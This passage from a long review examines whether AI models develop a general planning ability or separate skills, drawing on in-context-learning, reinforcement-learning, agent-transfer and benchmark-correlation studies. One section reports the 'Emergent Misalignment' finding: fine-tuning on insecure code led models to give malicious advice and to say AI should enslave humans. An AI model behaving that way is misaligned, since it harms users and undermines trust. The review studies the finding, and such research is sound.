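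The difference is easy to see with one number instead of eight. Suppose the training values were 1 and 3, the true value is 5, and the first example is x = 1, y = 5. The memorising strategy gives nearly all its weight to 3, which fits better than 1, and more examples cannot raise its estimate above 3. Ridge regression estimates 5/1.25 = 4 after the first example and 25/5.25, or about 4.8, after five identical examples in total.

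Raventós and colleagues then varied the amount of training per task, with these results:

| Training tasks (M) | Behaviour on new tasks | Effect of more training on the same tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Up to about 64 | Poor, like the memorising strategy | Moves toward memorising |
| Between about 64 and 16,384 | Better than the memorising strategy | Moves toward memorising |
| 32,768 or more | As good as ridge regression | Moves toward ridge regression |

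The threshold lay between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks. Above it, the transformer moved toward ridge regression even though memorising would have given a lower training loss. This is good evidence that gradient descent can favour a general solution that the objective does not require.

A smaller transformer had a lower threshold, between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks, and making it wider or deeper raised the threshold. This seems to conflict with Kirsch and colleagues' finding that general learning needs a large network. Both findings can be true if a network needs a minimum size to carry out the general procedure, but extra capacity makes memorising easier. A larger model trained on the same tasks may therefore be no more likely to find a shared solution.

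Later papers disagree about what happens in very long training. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) challenges the claim that transformers above the threshold approach only the general solution. In its experiments, they also kept approaching the memorising solution, in some cases faster. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) proposes instead that a model trained on more than some critical number of tasks never memorises. Because experiments are finite, it is hard to distinguish very slow memorising from none.

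The new tasks in Raventós and colleagues' experiment also came from the same distribution as the training tasks. *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025) tests a harder case, in which every w is a point on a sphere. The training tasks lie within a certain angle of one pole, and the test tasks around the opposite pole. Transformers succeeded on the test tasks only when the training region extended about 120° from its pole, which on an ordinary sphere covers three quarters of the surface. Training on a very large number of tasks from a small region would not have been enough.

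### Tasks that differ in kind

The experiments so far used thousands of variations on one problem. In *Studying the Effects of Task Diversity Using Small Mathematical Worlds*, Meng, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on up to 16 distinct tasks with whole numbers, such as adding, multiplying and reversing the digits. They then fine-tuned each transformer on 20 examples of a new task.

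Meng and colleagues found that a transformer trained on eight tasks got 72% of answers right on a new task, subtracting one, while a transformer trained on four tasks got 0.3%. The difference came largely from one of the eight tasks, adding one, without which accuracy fell to 17%. Training on all 16 tasks gave only 21%, partly because the researchers kept the total amount of training fixed, so the model practiced each task less. Doubling the training raised this to 36%. The model trained on eight tasks did poorly on other new tasks, scoring 8% on modular addition, less than 1% on finding the least common multiple, and zero on sorting.

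Transfer followed shared content, as the specialised-competences hypothesis predicts. But 16 tasks is far below the thresholds in the other experiments, and accuracy varied widely between training runs. Breadth may also have had benefits that these scores did not measure. Meng and colleagues could predict the answers to untrained tasks from the transformer's internal activity more accurately after broader training, even where the transformer could not produce those answers.

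*Task diversity produces systematic transfer but inhibits continual reinforcement learning* (Seth, Shah and colleagues, 2026) studies tasks that require steering. In its grid world, Banyan, an agent has to make a particular object by fetching, transforming and combining others in the right order. The agent sees the grid and the goal, but not the recipe. An unsuitable combination can use up an ingredient and end the attempt. Seth and colleagues could vary the map, the objects and the recipe's structure separately.

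Agents first trained on one set of tasks and then switched to another. Their success rate dropped sharply at the switch when the first set had little variety, but with enough variety they began the new set at nearly their old success rate, even when the new recipes required a different order of steps. Varied training had therefore given them something they could reuse to choose actions in new tasks.

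A longer experiment, with ten sets in a row, had a less encouraging result:

| Variety in each set | Success at the end of a set |
|---|---|
| 16 maps and 16 recipe structures | Rose from 69% on the first set to 94% on the tenth |
| 256 maps and 256 recipe structures | Rose only from 79% on the third set to 81% on the tenth |

The agents trained with more variety did keep improving at the first set, from 77% to 93%, without further practice on it. Seth and colleagues think further training refined the agents' knowledge of what the sets had in common at the expense of what was specific to each new one. Larger networks, a transformer and three methods for continual learning did not remove the problem, and it also appeared in Kinetix, a simulation of physical objects.

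Banyan is the best evidence here for shared steering, but it does not separate steering from knowledge. The same two objects always combine in the same way, so an agent that has learned these rules can use them in every task. Its transfer could therefore reflect knowledge, like Beth's map of the town, as much as an ability to plan. Transfer was also weaker in a task where the agent had to move objects by bumping into them. Even after training on 1,000 different object assignments, success fell by about 50 percentage points at the switch, compared with 95 points after training on one.

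Transfer between different games has been harder to achieve. *Retrieval-Augmented Decision Transformer* (2024) describes agents trained on 12 video games and tested on four others, with randomly generated levels. None of the methods it compares showed in-context learning on the new games. Twelve games may have been too few, since the experiments that found thresholds needed thousands of tasks that were much more similar to one another.

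### Many small skills, one smooth curve

Developers of large models often track the average loss, which falls smoothly and predictably as models and datasets grow. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) showed that many separate skills can produce this smooth curve, so it does not have to reflect a single ability that gradually improves.

They suppose that a network learns discrete pieces of knowledge or skill, which they call quanta. Each one is either learned or not, and networks learn the most useful ones first. The kth most common quantum is useful on a share of the data proportional to k^−(α+1), where α is a positive constant. If each quantum reduces the loss by the same amount wherever it applies, then after a network has learned the first n quanta, the loss that it could still remove is proportional to

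n^−α

With α = 0.4, each doubling of n cuts this remaining loss by about 24%. If every quantum takes up the same number of weights, the loss also falls as a power law in the network's size.

Michaud and colleagues tested the idea on 500 small puzzles. Each input contains 100 random bits and a marker showing which puzzle to solve. The answer depends on whether three particular bits contain an odd or even number of ones. For example, if a puzzle uses bits 4, 19 and 77, and their values are 1, 0 and 1, the answer is "even". Each puzzle has its own three bits, so knowing which bits one puzzle uses does not reveal the bits for another.

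Before it has learned a puzzle, a network can only guess, which gives a loss of 1 bit. Once it has learned the puzzle, the loss is close to zero. If a network learns the puzzles in order of frequency with α = 0.4, the average loss falls as follows:

| Puzzles learned | Average loss (bits) | Reduction from the latest puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | n/a |
| 1 | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| 10 | 0.27 | 0.014 |
| 100 | 0.065 | 0.0005 |

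When a network goes from guessing on the hundredth puzzle to answering it almost perfectly, its average across all puzzles hardly changes. Michaud and colleagues found that in real networks, the loss on each puzzle stayed level and then dropped, at different times for different puzzles, while the average loss fell smoothly. In a similar experiment in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026), the drop in the average was 22.6 times more spread out than the drop for a typical puzzle.

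Smooth improvement is therefore not evidence for or against a single core. In this experiment 500 separate skills produced it, but one gradually improving planner could produce the same curve. Even if the quantization model is correct, one of the quanta could be a planner that many domains share.

The evidence from language models is much weaker. Michaud and colleagues examined Pythia, a family of models of different sizes. A few predictions improved suddenly at one size, but most improved gradually over several sizes. They interpret the gradual improvement as several skills contributing to each prediction, but acknowledge that a smooth underlying process might be a simpler explanation. They also grouped the smallest model's predictions by which changes to its weights would improve them. Some groups corresponded to a clear skill, such as continuing a sequence of numbers, but the method was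 too imprecise to test the theory closely.

Later work has qualified the model even for puzzles. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the rate at which loss falls depends on the version of gradient descent, and that the best versions fit neither the quantization model nor a rival exactly. Skills may also depend on each other. In experiments described in *On the creation of narrow AI* (2025), networks sometimes had to train on broad data to learn one narrow skill, because learning simpler skills helped them learn harder ones.

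### How a generalist can outperform its specialists

The *SEAgent* generalist outperformed the specialists it had learned from, which might suggest it had developed an ability they all lacked. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) identify three ways a model trained on the output of many experts can do better than any one of them. They created a fictional world of people, places and other entities, gave simulated experts partial knowledge of it, and trained language models on what the experts wrote.

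A model can cancel out the experts' errors if those errors are independent. When 100 experts each had only 20% of the facts right, the model answered more than 80% of questions correctly. The wrong answers varied from expert to expert, so the correct one was usually the most common. This worked only when the model gave its most probable answer, and it did little better than the experts when it sampled answers in proportion to their probability.

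A model can also combine the knowledge of experts in different subjects. Abreu and colleagues gave each expert 1% or 10% of the facts, concentrated in certain subjects. With enough experts, the model reached nearly perfect accuracy, as long as the experts wrote mainly about what they knew. If people write just as often about subjects they misunderstand, and share the same misconceptions, the advantage can disappear.

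In the hardest case, the model has to answer questions that no single expert could. For example, one expert might know where a person was born and another might know who governs that place, and the model is asked who governs the person's birthplace. Abreu and colleagues trained a model on all the individual facts and on 80,000 combined facts that single experts knew. It answered 34% of the questions that required two experts, compared with 20% for simple guessing strategies. Rephrasing the individual facts in different ways raised this to 37%. When the model wrote down the intermediate fact, it scored over 60%, but each step was then a question that some expert could answer.

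Outperforming every specialist is weak evidence for a new general ability, because two of the three routes need only a good record of what different experts know, and the third worked poorly unless the model wrote out its steps. Abreu and colleagues tested factual knowledge, so their results do not show how well a model could combine specialists' plans. They acknowledge that their framework leaves out the discovery of new skills.

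### What toy tasks leave out

We can't convert the thresholds into a number of real domains, because we can't tell whether chess, law and programming would count as three tasks or as millions. In Kirsch and colleagues' experiment, two scramblings of the same digits count as two tasks. A language model's training data has no natural division into tasks, a problem that Raventós and colleagues raise themselves.

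The experiments with clear thresholds also used tasks that one short procedure can solve. Ridge regression works for every possible w, so training had a general solution to find. Chess, bargaining and laboratory work may not share a procedure that simple, in which case no amount of breadth in training would produce one. The networks were also tiny by current standards, and Seth and colleagues say that much larger ones might behave differently.

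Few of these experiments required a network to choose actions. *Context and Diversity Matter* (2025) uses many versions of a pole balanced on a cart and 32,000 randomly generated mazes, but it trains only world models, which do not act. Seth and colleagues trained agents that do, but the rules for combining objects never changed. A more direct test would train agents in a few to thousands of worlds, each with its own rules, and then give them the complete rules of a new one. If agents trained in more worlds planned better in the new one, knowledge of its rules could not explain the difference, because every agent would have them.

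## Whether training in one domain improves others

Researchers can also look for a shared steering ability by training an already capable language model further in one domain, such as mathematics, and measuring how its scores change in others. Wide gains would favour a general steering core, while gains only in closely related domains would favour specialised competences. But pretraining covers most domains, so wide gains may only mean that the extra training helped the model use what it had already learned.

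### Practice on answers that a program can check

Most of these experiments use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which doesn't require anyone to write out the reasoning. A program compares the model's answer with the known solution, or runs its code against tests, and returns a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure.

In the most common algorithm, GRPO, the model writes a group of answers to the same problem. An answer with reward R then gets the score

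A = (R − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Training makes answers with a positive A more likely and answers with a negative A less likely. If two answers out of eight are right, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so A is +1.73 for each right answer and −0.58 for each wrong one. If all eight are wrong, none is better than the others and the model learns nothing from the problem. The method therefore works only on problems that the model can already solve some of the time.

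The main alternative is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates worked solutions, often from a stronger model.

### From mathematics to other subjects

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tested more than 20 models tuned for reasoning. Most of those that did well at mathematics failed to transfer their gains to other domains. The best predictor of transfer was the training method. Models trained by reinforcement learning transferred their gains consistently better than models trained by imitation.

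Huan and colleagues then compared the two methods on one model, Qwen3-14B-Base, using only mathematics problems. One copy practised by reinforcement learning, and another imitated the reasoning of a larger model. These are some of their results, in per cent:

| Test | Before | Reinforcement learning | Imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 13.0 | 55.7 | 52.0 |
| GPQA (advanced science) | 42.6 | 57.7 | 55.9 |
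| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.7 | 40.6 | 21.9 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 10.7 | 65.4 | 68.6 |
| HeadQA (medicine) | 37.6 | 40.2 | 34.8 |
| CoQA (questions in conversation) | 10.0 | 28.2 | 1.7 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2 | 70.0 | 42.3 |

Practice at mathematics alone raised the planning score by more than 50 points, which is consistent with a steering core. But imitation raised it just as much while badly damaging conversation and instruction-following. The model's starting score of 10.7% may also reflect a failure to put answers in the expected form. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports that better formatting accounted for far more of the improvement in its experiments than better reasoning did. Huan and colleagues' scores cannot separate the effects of formatting and reasoning.

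Planning also accounts for most of the summary measure of transfer, which is based on relative gains. The sixfold rise on the planning test makes up about 87% of the total relative gain on the four reasoning tests outside mathematics, while medicine makes up about 1%.

Some of reinforcement learning's advantage over imitation came from doing less damage to the model's other skills. It changed the model's internal activity and word choice less than imitation did. This helps explain why the model kept its other skills, but it doesn't show that those skills improved.

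In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) compared six domains: mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles, reading tables, and "simulation" (working out what a program does without running it). They trained Qwen2.5 models with 7 billion and 32 billion weights on either 3,000 problems from a single domain or all 18,000 together.

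Models improved at mathematics, programming and science after training in other domains, but improved substantially at logic, simulation and tables only after training in those same domains. Cheng and colleagues suspect that the first group benefited because pretraining had covered it heavily, so a little training in any domain brought out existing knowledge. Even in mathematics and programming, training in other domains helped much less on the hardest tests. Training on a mixture of all six domains worked about as well for each domain as training on that domain alone, and sometimes better.

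More specialised training could also worsen performance in other domains. When Cheng and colleagues kept mainly the harder mathematics problems, the 7-billion-weight model's score on AIME rose from 15.8% to 21.7%, but its score on HumanEval, a set of simple programming tasks, fell from 82.3% to 73.1%.

In larger training runs, the researchers also trained two models of different sizes on 92,000 problems from all six domains. On zebra puzzles, in which the solver deduces who lives in which house from a list of clues, the smaller model scored 39.4, while three rival models trained mostly on mathematics and science scored 1.0 or less. But the smaller model's training had included zebra puzzles. On two tests from outside the six domains, it did slightly worse than the best of those rivals. The larger model led on both tests, though by only 0.2 points on one of them.

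Training in one domain can therefore improve performance in others, but in these experiments it helped most in domains that the model's earlier training had covered well. It helped little with unfamiliar logic puzzles, where general problem-solving skill should have been useful.

### New ability or more reliable ability

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, questioned whether such training adds any ability at all. They gave each model many attempts at every problem and measured pass@k, the share of problems it solved at least once in k attempts. If a single attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success is

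1 − (1 − p)^k

A model with a 2% chance of solving a problem on each attempt has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 128 attempts. A model that nearly always fails can therefore still be able to solve a problem, in the sense that it finds the solution given enough attempts.

Suppose a model solves each of two problems in 10% of attempts. Training raises its success rate on the first to 90% and lowers its success rate on the second to zero. Average success on one attempt rises from 10% to 45%, but pass@128, the expected share of problems solved at least once in 128 attempts, falls from almost 100% to 50%.

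Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with few attempts, but the original models overtook them with many. On one mathematics test, an original 32-billion-weight model was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts. Lucky guesses do not seem to explain the result. When Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind the original model's right answers to 25 of the hardest problems in one set, they found at least one sound solution for 24 of them. They concluded that the original model sets the limit of what reinforcement learning can reach, although imitating a stronger model can extend that limit.

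*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* examines 29 school-level problems that a small model answered correctly only after training. Given up to 64 attempts at each problem, the untrained model solved all 29.

Several papers have replied to Yue and colleagues. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) proposes a stricter version of pass@k that also checks the reasoning, and concludes that training promotes correct reasoning. Cheng and colleagues found that the answer depends on the task and the model. On AIME, their smaller trained model lost its lead over the base model at 64 attempts, as Yue and colleagues would expect, but the larger one kept its lead throughout. On zebra puzzles, training let both models solve puzzles they could not solve before.

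The best counterexample comes from *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, in which Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to simplify logic circuits. Within 16 attempts, the trained model produced valid short solutions that the starting model rarely found in 1,024. It had learned to combine several small steps into one and could apply these combined steps to new variables and to a pattern that training had never required.

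New strategies of this sort are built from parts that the model already has, and several experiments suggest that missing parts are a harder limit:

- *Primitives and Paths* (2026) describes experiments by Yuan and colleagues, who taught a model two functions, f and g, separately. Reinforcement learning then helped it learn to compute f(g(x)), which it had never seen.
- In *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), a model learned to write programs that simulate bouncing objects. It could handle harder versions and new combinations, but its success on qualitatively different kinds of motion stayed near zero.
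- *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) reports weak transfer from basic skills to harder tasks that also needed an operation the model had not practised.
- In *Select and Improve* (2026), models that had seen only forward reasoning did not discover backward reasoning through reinforcement learning. Models that had seen both quickly learned which problems suited each.

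Yue and colleagues' result, even where it holds, does not count against a steering core, because pretraining might have produced a core that works unreliably and reinforcement learning might make it reliable. *Primitives and Paths* also cites Gandhi and colleagues, who found that models improve more under reinforcement learning if they already tend to check their work, backtrack, set subgoals and reason backward from the goal. Setting subgoals and reasoning backward are ways of steering that are useful in many domains. However, the same review cites Qin and colleagues, who found that reinforcement learning mostly made models better at carrying out solutions to familiar kinds of problem, while weak planning still limited them on newer kinds.

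### Agents in unfamiliar environments

A mathematics problem has one answer, but an agent has to choose a series of actions and respond to what happens. Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, trained agents in one text-based environment and tested them in four others. Their environments were an online shop (WebShop), a search engine (SearchQA), a crafting game (TextCraft), a simulated household (ALFWorld) and a grid world (BabyAI). For agents built on a 7-billion-weight Qwen2.5 model, success changed as follows, in percentage points:

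| Trained in | Change there | Average change in the other four | Worst and best of the other four |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | +57.9 | +4.8 | −2.4 and +12.2 |
| SearchQA | +14.9 | +5.9 | −9.8 and +18.5 |
| TextCraft | +47.3 | +6.7 | +1.0 and +11.0 |
| ALFWorld | +65.4 | +3.1 | −1.6 and +5.9 |
| BabyAI | +21.8 | −3.2 | −18.3 and +5.6 |

The agents gained an average of about 41 points in the environment they were trained in and 3 points in others. But they generalised well within a single environment. Training only on easy shopping tasks raised success on hard ones by 60 points.

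This result is what we would expect if competences are specialised, but the test is also hard for an agent with a steering core, because the environments differ in what the agent needs to know, what it sees and which commands it can give. An agent with a good plan still fails if it phrases its commands in a way the environment does not accept. Xi and colleagues found that transfer was sensitive to these differences. They got better results when they trained an agent in several environments, either in sequence or mixed together.

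Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, studied which features of a training environment make transfer more likely. They trained Llama-3.1-8B in one of four environments at a time. In their early experiments, success in unfamiliar environments fell as success in the training environment rose, so they were partly looking for training that caused less of this decline.

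In one study, training transferred better from environments that required complex plans and presented the agent with a lot of information. Similar subject matter was not the main factor. Training on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes around a grid, prepared the model for a simulated science laboratory better than training on ALFWorld did, although ALFWorld's household tasks look much more like laboratory work.

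This is better evidence for shared steering than anything in Xi and colleagues' table, because the gain did not follow shared content. But four environments are too few to separate the effect of planning from that of the amount of information. Sokoban and ALFWorld scored similarly on Liu and colleagues' measure of planning complexity (44.0 and 42.0), but Sokoban scored about twice as high on their measure of information (3,114 and 1,572). Adding irrelevant details to an environment, without changing the task, also improved transfer. The model may have learned to pick out what matters from a crowded description, which is a broad skill but not the same as planning.

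### Skills that agents write for themselves

Agents can also keep what they learn outside their weights. After practice, an agent writes a procedure, a checklist or some code, which developers call a skill, and reads it before later tasks. Piao, Wang and Chen (2026), in *Do Self-Evolving Skills Generalize to Held-Out Tasks?*, tested whether these skills help on new tasks. They ran five methods that revise skills repeatedly, and one that writes a skill once, on six sets of tasks including spreadsheet editing, bug fixing and health questions.

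Of the 36 final skills, 21 improved results on the training tasks. Only 5 of those 21 kept the full gain on new tasks, while 13 kept part of it and 3 kept none. Ten of the 36 made the agent perform worse than it did with no skill. These counts are rough because each test had only 17 to 40 tasks, so a single task could move a score by up to 5.9 points.

The new tasks were also very similar to the old ones. An agent that had practised on spreadsheets faced other spreadsheets, and one that had fixed bugs faced bugs in other code repositories. Piao and colleagues did not test transfer between kinds of task, but a loss even on tasks this similar is discouraging for anyone who hopes such skills will transfer more widely.

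The skills that transferred badly often applied a fix for one task to every task. One skill instructed the agent to create a summary file when a task required one. A later edit made the agent create one every time, which raised the training score by 5 points and lowered the test score by 5. Piao and colleagues got better results by giving the model a general guide to writing skills, which it used to write a new skill for each task. The guide covered topics such as reading a task, choosing tools and checking the result. This method had the best score on all six sets, though it also let the agent check its output and retry once. It is not yet known whether a guide learned on one kind of task helps with another.

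Transfer between different tasks has been uneven. In *PyRUA-REAL* (2026), a library of skills from earlier robot tasks raised average success on eight new tasks from 21.3% to 40.0%, but success did not improve on three of them. *SkillComposer* (2026) describes a model that learned to write skills for agent tasks and then wrote them for programming problems. The programming score rose from 81.4% to 82.9%, compared with 84.0% after training on programming itself. *SkillComposer* calls the ability to write skills general-purpose, but a gain of 1.5 points is weak evidence for that claim.

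### The argument of Sutskever and Patel

In the November 2025 podcast episode *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, Dwarkesh Patel discussed these limits with Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence. Sutskever was puzzled that models did so well on hard tests yet had so little economic effect. He described asking a model to fix a bug. The model fixes it but introduces a second bug, and when the user points that out, it brings back the first.

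In Sutskever's explanation, developers can pretrain on nearly all the text they have, but they must choose which tasks to use for reinforcement learning. He had heard that every company has teams producing new training environments, and he suspected that these teams take inspiration from the tests on which they want the next model to do well. If models also generalise poorly, they will score highly on those tests but do worse than expected on other tasks.

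Sutskever compared this to two students. The first practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours, learns every technique and becomes one of the best. The second practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Patel agreed that the second would probably have the better career. Sutskever said that models are like the first student, only more so, and that they "generalize dramatically worse than people". In his view, even a 15-year-old, who has seen a tiny fraction of a model's data and knows much less, understands what they do know more deeply.

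The need for so much targeted practice is some evidence that transfer is weak. If training on contest problems produced good judgment about software in general, developers would have less reason to build a separate environment for each kind of work. They would still build some, because competition makes small improvements worth paying for and even an excellent general planner has to learn how a particular program or company works. The comparison with students also leaves out pretraining, which, as Patel suggested, may already contain the equivalent of the 10,000 hours.

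Patel suggested that developers could either keep widening the set of environments or look for a method that learns from one environment and improves at others. The argument for widening the set is that many narrow environments may together produce a general skill, as large numbers of tasks did in some experiments with small models. Results from larger models give this some support. In *Agent World Model* (2026), training in 10 artificial environments made an agent much worse on outside tests, but training in 100 made it better, and 526 better still. *Agent-World* (2026) reports that average scores on four tests of tool use rose from 18.4% with no training environments to 38.5% with 1,978, with smaller improvements after the first 500.

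A growing collection of separate skills could produce the same rise, because a larger collection is more likely to include something close to each test. *Agent-World* attributes the rapid early gains to better coverage of important patterns of interaction. Its environments and tests also all involve using software tools. *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (2026) argues that developers should also vary the environments' rules, because adding tasks to a single world does not train an agent to adapt to another.

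Sutskever's example of the students suggests a better measure, which is how much practice a model needs in a new domain. Researchers could apply it to language models by adapting the test suggested for small agents, which varies the number of training worlds and supplies the rules of a new one. They would keep the total amount of training the same and exclude whole families of environments from training. A model that has learned a general skill should learn faster even in a family unlike anything in training. If it has learned a collection of separate skills instead, the benefit should be limited to families closely related to one in the training set, and should disappear if researchers remove that one and train again.

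Sutskever's complaint is mainly about how much training models need to learn, while the reply is about how competent they become, so both sides could be right. A training method might need thousands of environments where a person needs one, and still produce a system that plans well in new environments. GPT-6 Astra's efficient play in ARC-AGI-3 is compatible with that outcome, although the model may have practised on many similar games.

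### When narrow training changes behaviour widely

Some narrow training has wide effects on a model's behavior, but not on its competence. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o and other models to write code with security flaws without warning the user. The models then sometimes behaved badly in conversations unrelated to code, for example by giving malicious advice or declaring that AI should enslave humans. The effect did not appear when the user in the training examples asked for the same code for a legitimate reason, such as a computer-security class.

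The examples' implied purpose therefore seems to have mattered more than the code. Training changed a disposition that affects many kinds of output, but it did not teach the models to do anything difficult in other areas, since they could already have written the replies they gave there. A model could have a single character that shows in everything it writes and still use separate skills to plan a chess game and a sales negotiation.

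## What correlated test scores show

Besides running training experiments on a single model, researchers can compare the test scores of many finished models. If models that do well on one test tend to do well on the others, a single number for each model can summarise much of the difference between them. Psychologists have long known of this pattern in people, and it is even stronger in language models. Some researchers treat it as evidence of general ability, but it can arise in several ways without a shared mechanism.

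### How one dimension can summarise many tests

The analysis starts from the correlation r between each pair of tests. The value of r is 1 if the two scores rise and fall exactly in step from model to model, and 0 if one score does not help predict the other.

The simplest method is principal component analysis. The researcher rescales the tests so that each contributes one unit of variance, then finds the weighted sum of scores that captures as much of the total as possible. This sum is the first principal component. With K tests, if every pair has the same positive correlation r, the first component's share of the variance is

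(1 + (K − 1)·r) / K

For five tests, the share is 60% if r is 0.5 and 90% if r is 0.875. The share is 20% even if r is 0, so high percentages are less impressive when there are few tests. Factor analysis is similar, but it excludes variance specific to one test, such as the effect of an odd answer format. Percentages from the two methods are therefore only roughly comparable.

### From three factors to one

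Burnell, Hao and colleagues published the first factor analysis of language models, *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, in 2023. They found three factors, which they interpreted as comprehension, reasoning and language modelling (predicting the next token of ordinary text). The statistical fit was poor, as they expected with only 29 models, and the factors had correlations of up to 0.51. Models tuned to follow instructions tended to score higher on the reasoning factor and lower on language modelling. Tuned models may predict ordinary text less well only because they have learned to answer questions instead of continuing passages, so this pattern may not be evidence of separate abilities.

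A larger study, *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2024), found a much stronger general factor. Based on a theory of human abilities, Ilić and Gignac expected four narrower factors beneath it, but they could not fit that model to the data. The model that did fit had a general factor behind all 12 tests and a weaker factor for knowledge and reading. The average correlation between tests was 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 in people. Part of the difference is due to test length, because chance affects scores on long tests less. Among the six shortest tests, the average correlation was 0.63.

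Ruan and colleagues (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, analysed test scores from models that had only been pretrained. The first component was a weighted average of all the tests, the second emphasised mathematics and programming, and the third mainly reflected programming. *Danoliteracy of Generative Large Language Models* (2024) reports that one component explained 75% of the variance in scores across eight tests in Danish.

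More recent analyses also find a dominant dimension. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) partly attributes its general factor to a fault in current tests, many of which measure the same thing. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, studied how the factor changed as developers released new models. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, used the largest sample and asked whether the factor mostly measured model size.

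| Study | Models | Tests | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | Three factors: 33%, 31% and 17% |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | General factor: 66% |
| Ruan and colleagues | 77 | 7 | First component: about 80%; first three: 97% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | One factor: 75% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | First component: 90% |
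| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 | Largest of five factors: 72% of the variance that the tests share |

The number of factors depends on the choice of tests. Burnell and colleagues included several tests of next-token prediction, which formed a separate factor, while Ilić and Gignac included none. The *ADELE technical blog*, from a project on AI evaluation, attributes such conflicting results partly to the lack of a sufficiently broad set of tests, something psychologists took decades to assemble for people.

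The choice of scale matters as well. Kearns first analysed ordinary percentage scores and found the dominant factor. He then converted each score b, on a test where guessing earns c, to

log[(b − c) / (1 − b)]

On a test with four options per question, this makes a rise from 90% to 95% count 2.7 times as much as a rise from 50% to 55%. With the converted scores, the dominant factor was replaced by three factors that explained 41%, 37% and 14% of the shared variance. Kearns credits his final model, which also accounts for model size, with removing the dominant factor. But the factor split almost identically when he converted the scores without accounting for size, so the change of scale seems to have been responsible.

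Krakauer argues that the general factor has weakened as developers have built models that specialise in reasoning. On four tests, the first component explained 92% of the variance among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64% among four models released after September 2024. Krakauer acknowledges that four models are too few to confirm the result.

He also removed the first component from the scores of all 19 models and found that most of the remaining correlations between tests were negative, with an average of −0.24. A negative average is almost inevitable here, so it is not good evidence that improving at one kind of task makes a model worse at another. The first component was close to a plain average of the five tests, and once a model's average is subtracted, its remaining scores must sum to zero, so a high score on one test must be offset by low scores on others. With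 five tests, this alone produces an average correlation of about −1/4.

Among individual pairs, competition mathematics and advanced science still had a correlation of +0.59, school arithmetic and programming had one of +0.53, and school arithmetic and advanced science had one of −0.80. These correlations suggest some structure beyond the general factor, though 19 models are too few to establish it firmly.

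### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines 41 tests into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It estimates the tests' relative difficulty from models that have taken more than one of them, and models score higher on the index by doing better on harder tests. Old and new models can therefore be compared even if they have no test in common. Epoch finds that the index matches scores on individual tests very well. This match is the evidence for a single dimension, because the method assumes one and would produce an index whether or not it existed.

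In Epoch AI's data, test scores also correlate strongly across subjects. The median rank correlation is 0.68 between tests from different categories, such as mathematics and programming, and 0.79 between tests from the same category. We would expect a larger gap between these figures if competences were specialised and nothing else made scores rise together.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025) found that the first component, general capability, captured about half the variance in test scores. A second component barely stood out from random noise, and no others did. It gave positive weight to tests in which a model operates a computer, does office work or runs a factory in a video game, and negative weight to tests of vision and very hard mathematics. Epoch named it "Claudiness" because several versions of Anthropic's Claude had the highest scores on it,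 while GPT-5 had one of the lowest.

This component is relevant to steering because the tests with positive weights require long series of actions. But those tests also overlap heavily in content, since most involve using software, and the pattern may reflect one company's priorities. Anthropic had concentrated on programming agents, and this did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics.

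Epoch describes two possible explanations for the general dimension. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability determines performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, and developers can only raise or lower that ability. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate and each requires its own work, but developers improve them all because customers want them all. Scores would look much the same in both worlds. Epoch considers Claudiness slight evidence for the contingent world, and finds stronger evidence in developers' heavy spending on specialised training data.

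### Thomson's sampling model

Psychologists had the same argument a century ago. In 1904 Charles Spearman attributed the correlations between people's scores on different tests to a single general intelligence. In 1916 Godfrey Thomson proposed that the correlations could instead arise because different tests draw on overlapping samples of many small abilities.

Suppose a mind has 100 elements, such as facts, habits and procedures. The strength of each element varies from person to person, independently of the others. Each test draws on 50 elements chosen at random, and a person's score is the sum of their strengths in those 50.

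Any given element has a one-in-two chance of being in the first test and the same chance of being in the second. On average, the two tests therefore share 100 × ½ × ½ = 25 elements. If each element has variance v, each score has variance 50v, and the shared elements give the two scores a covariance of 25v. The correlation is

r = 25v / 50v = 0.5

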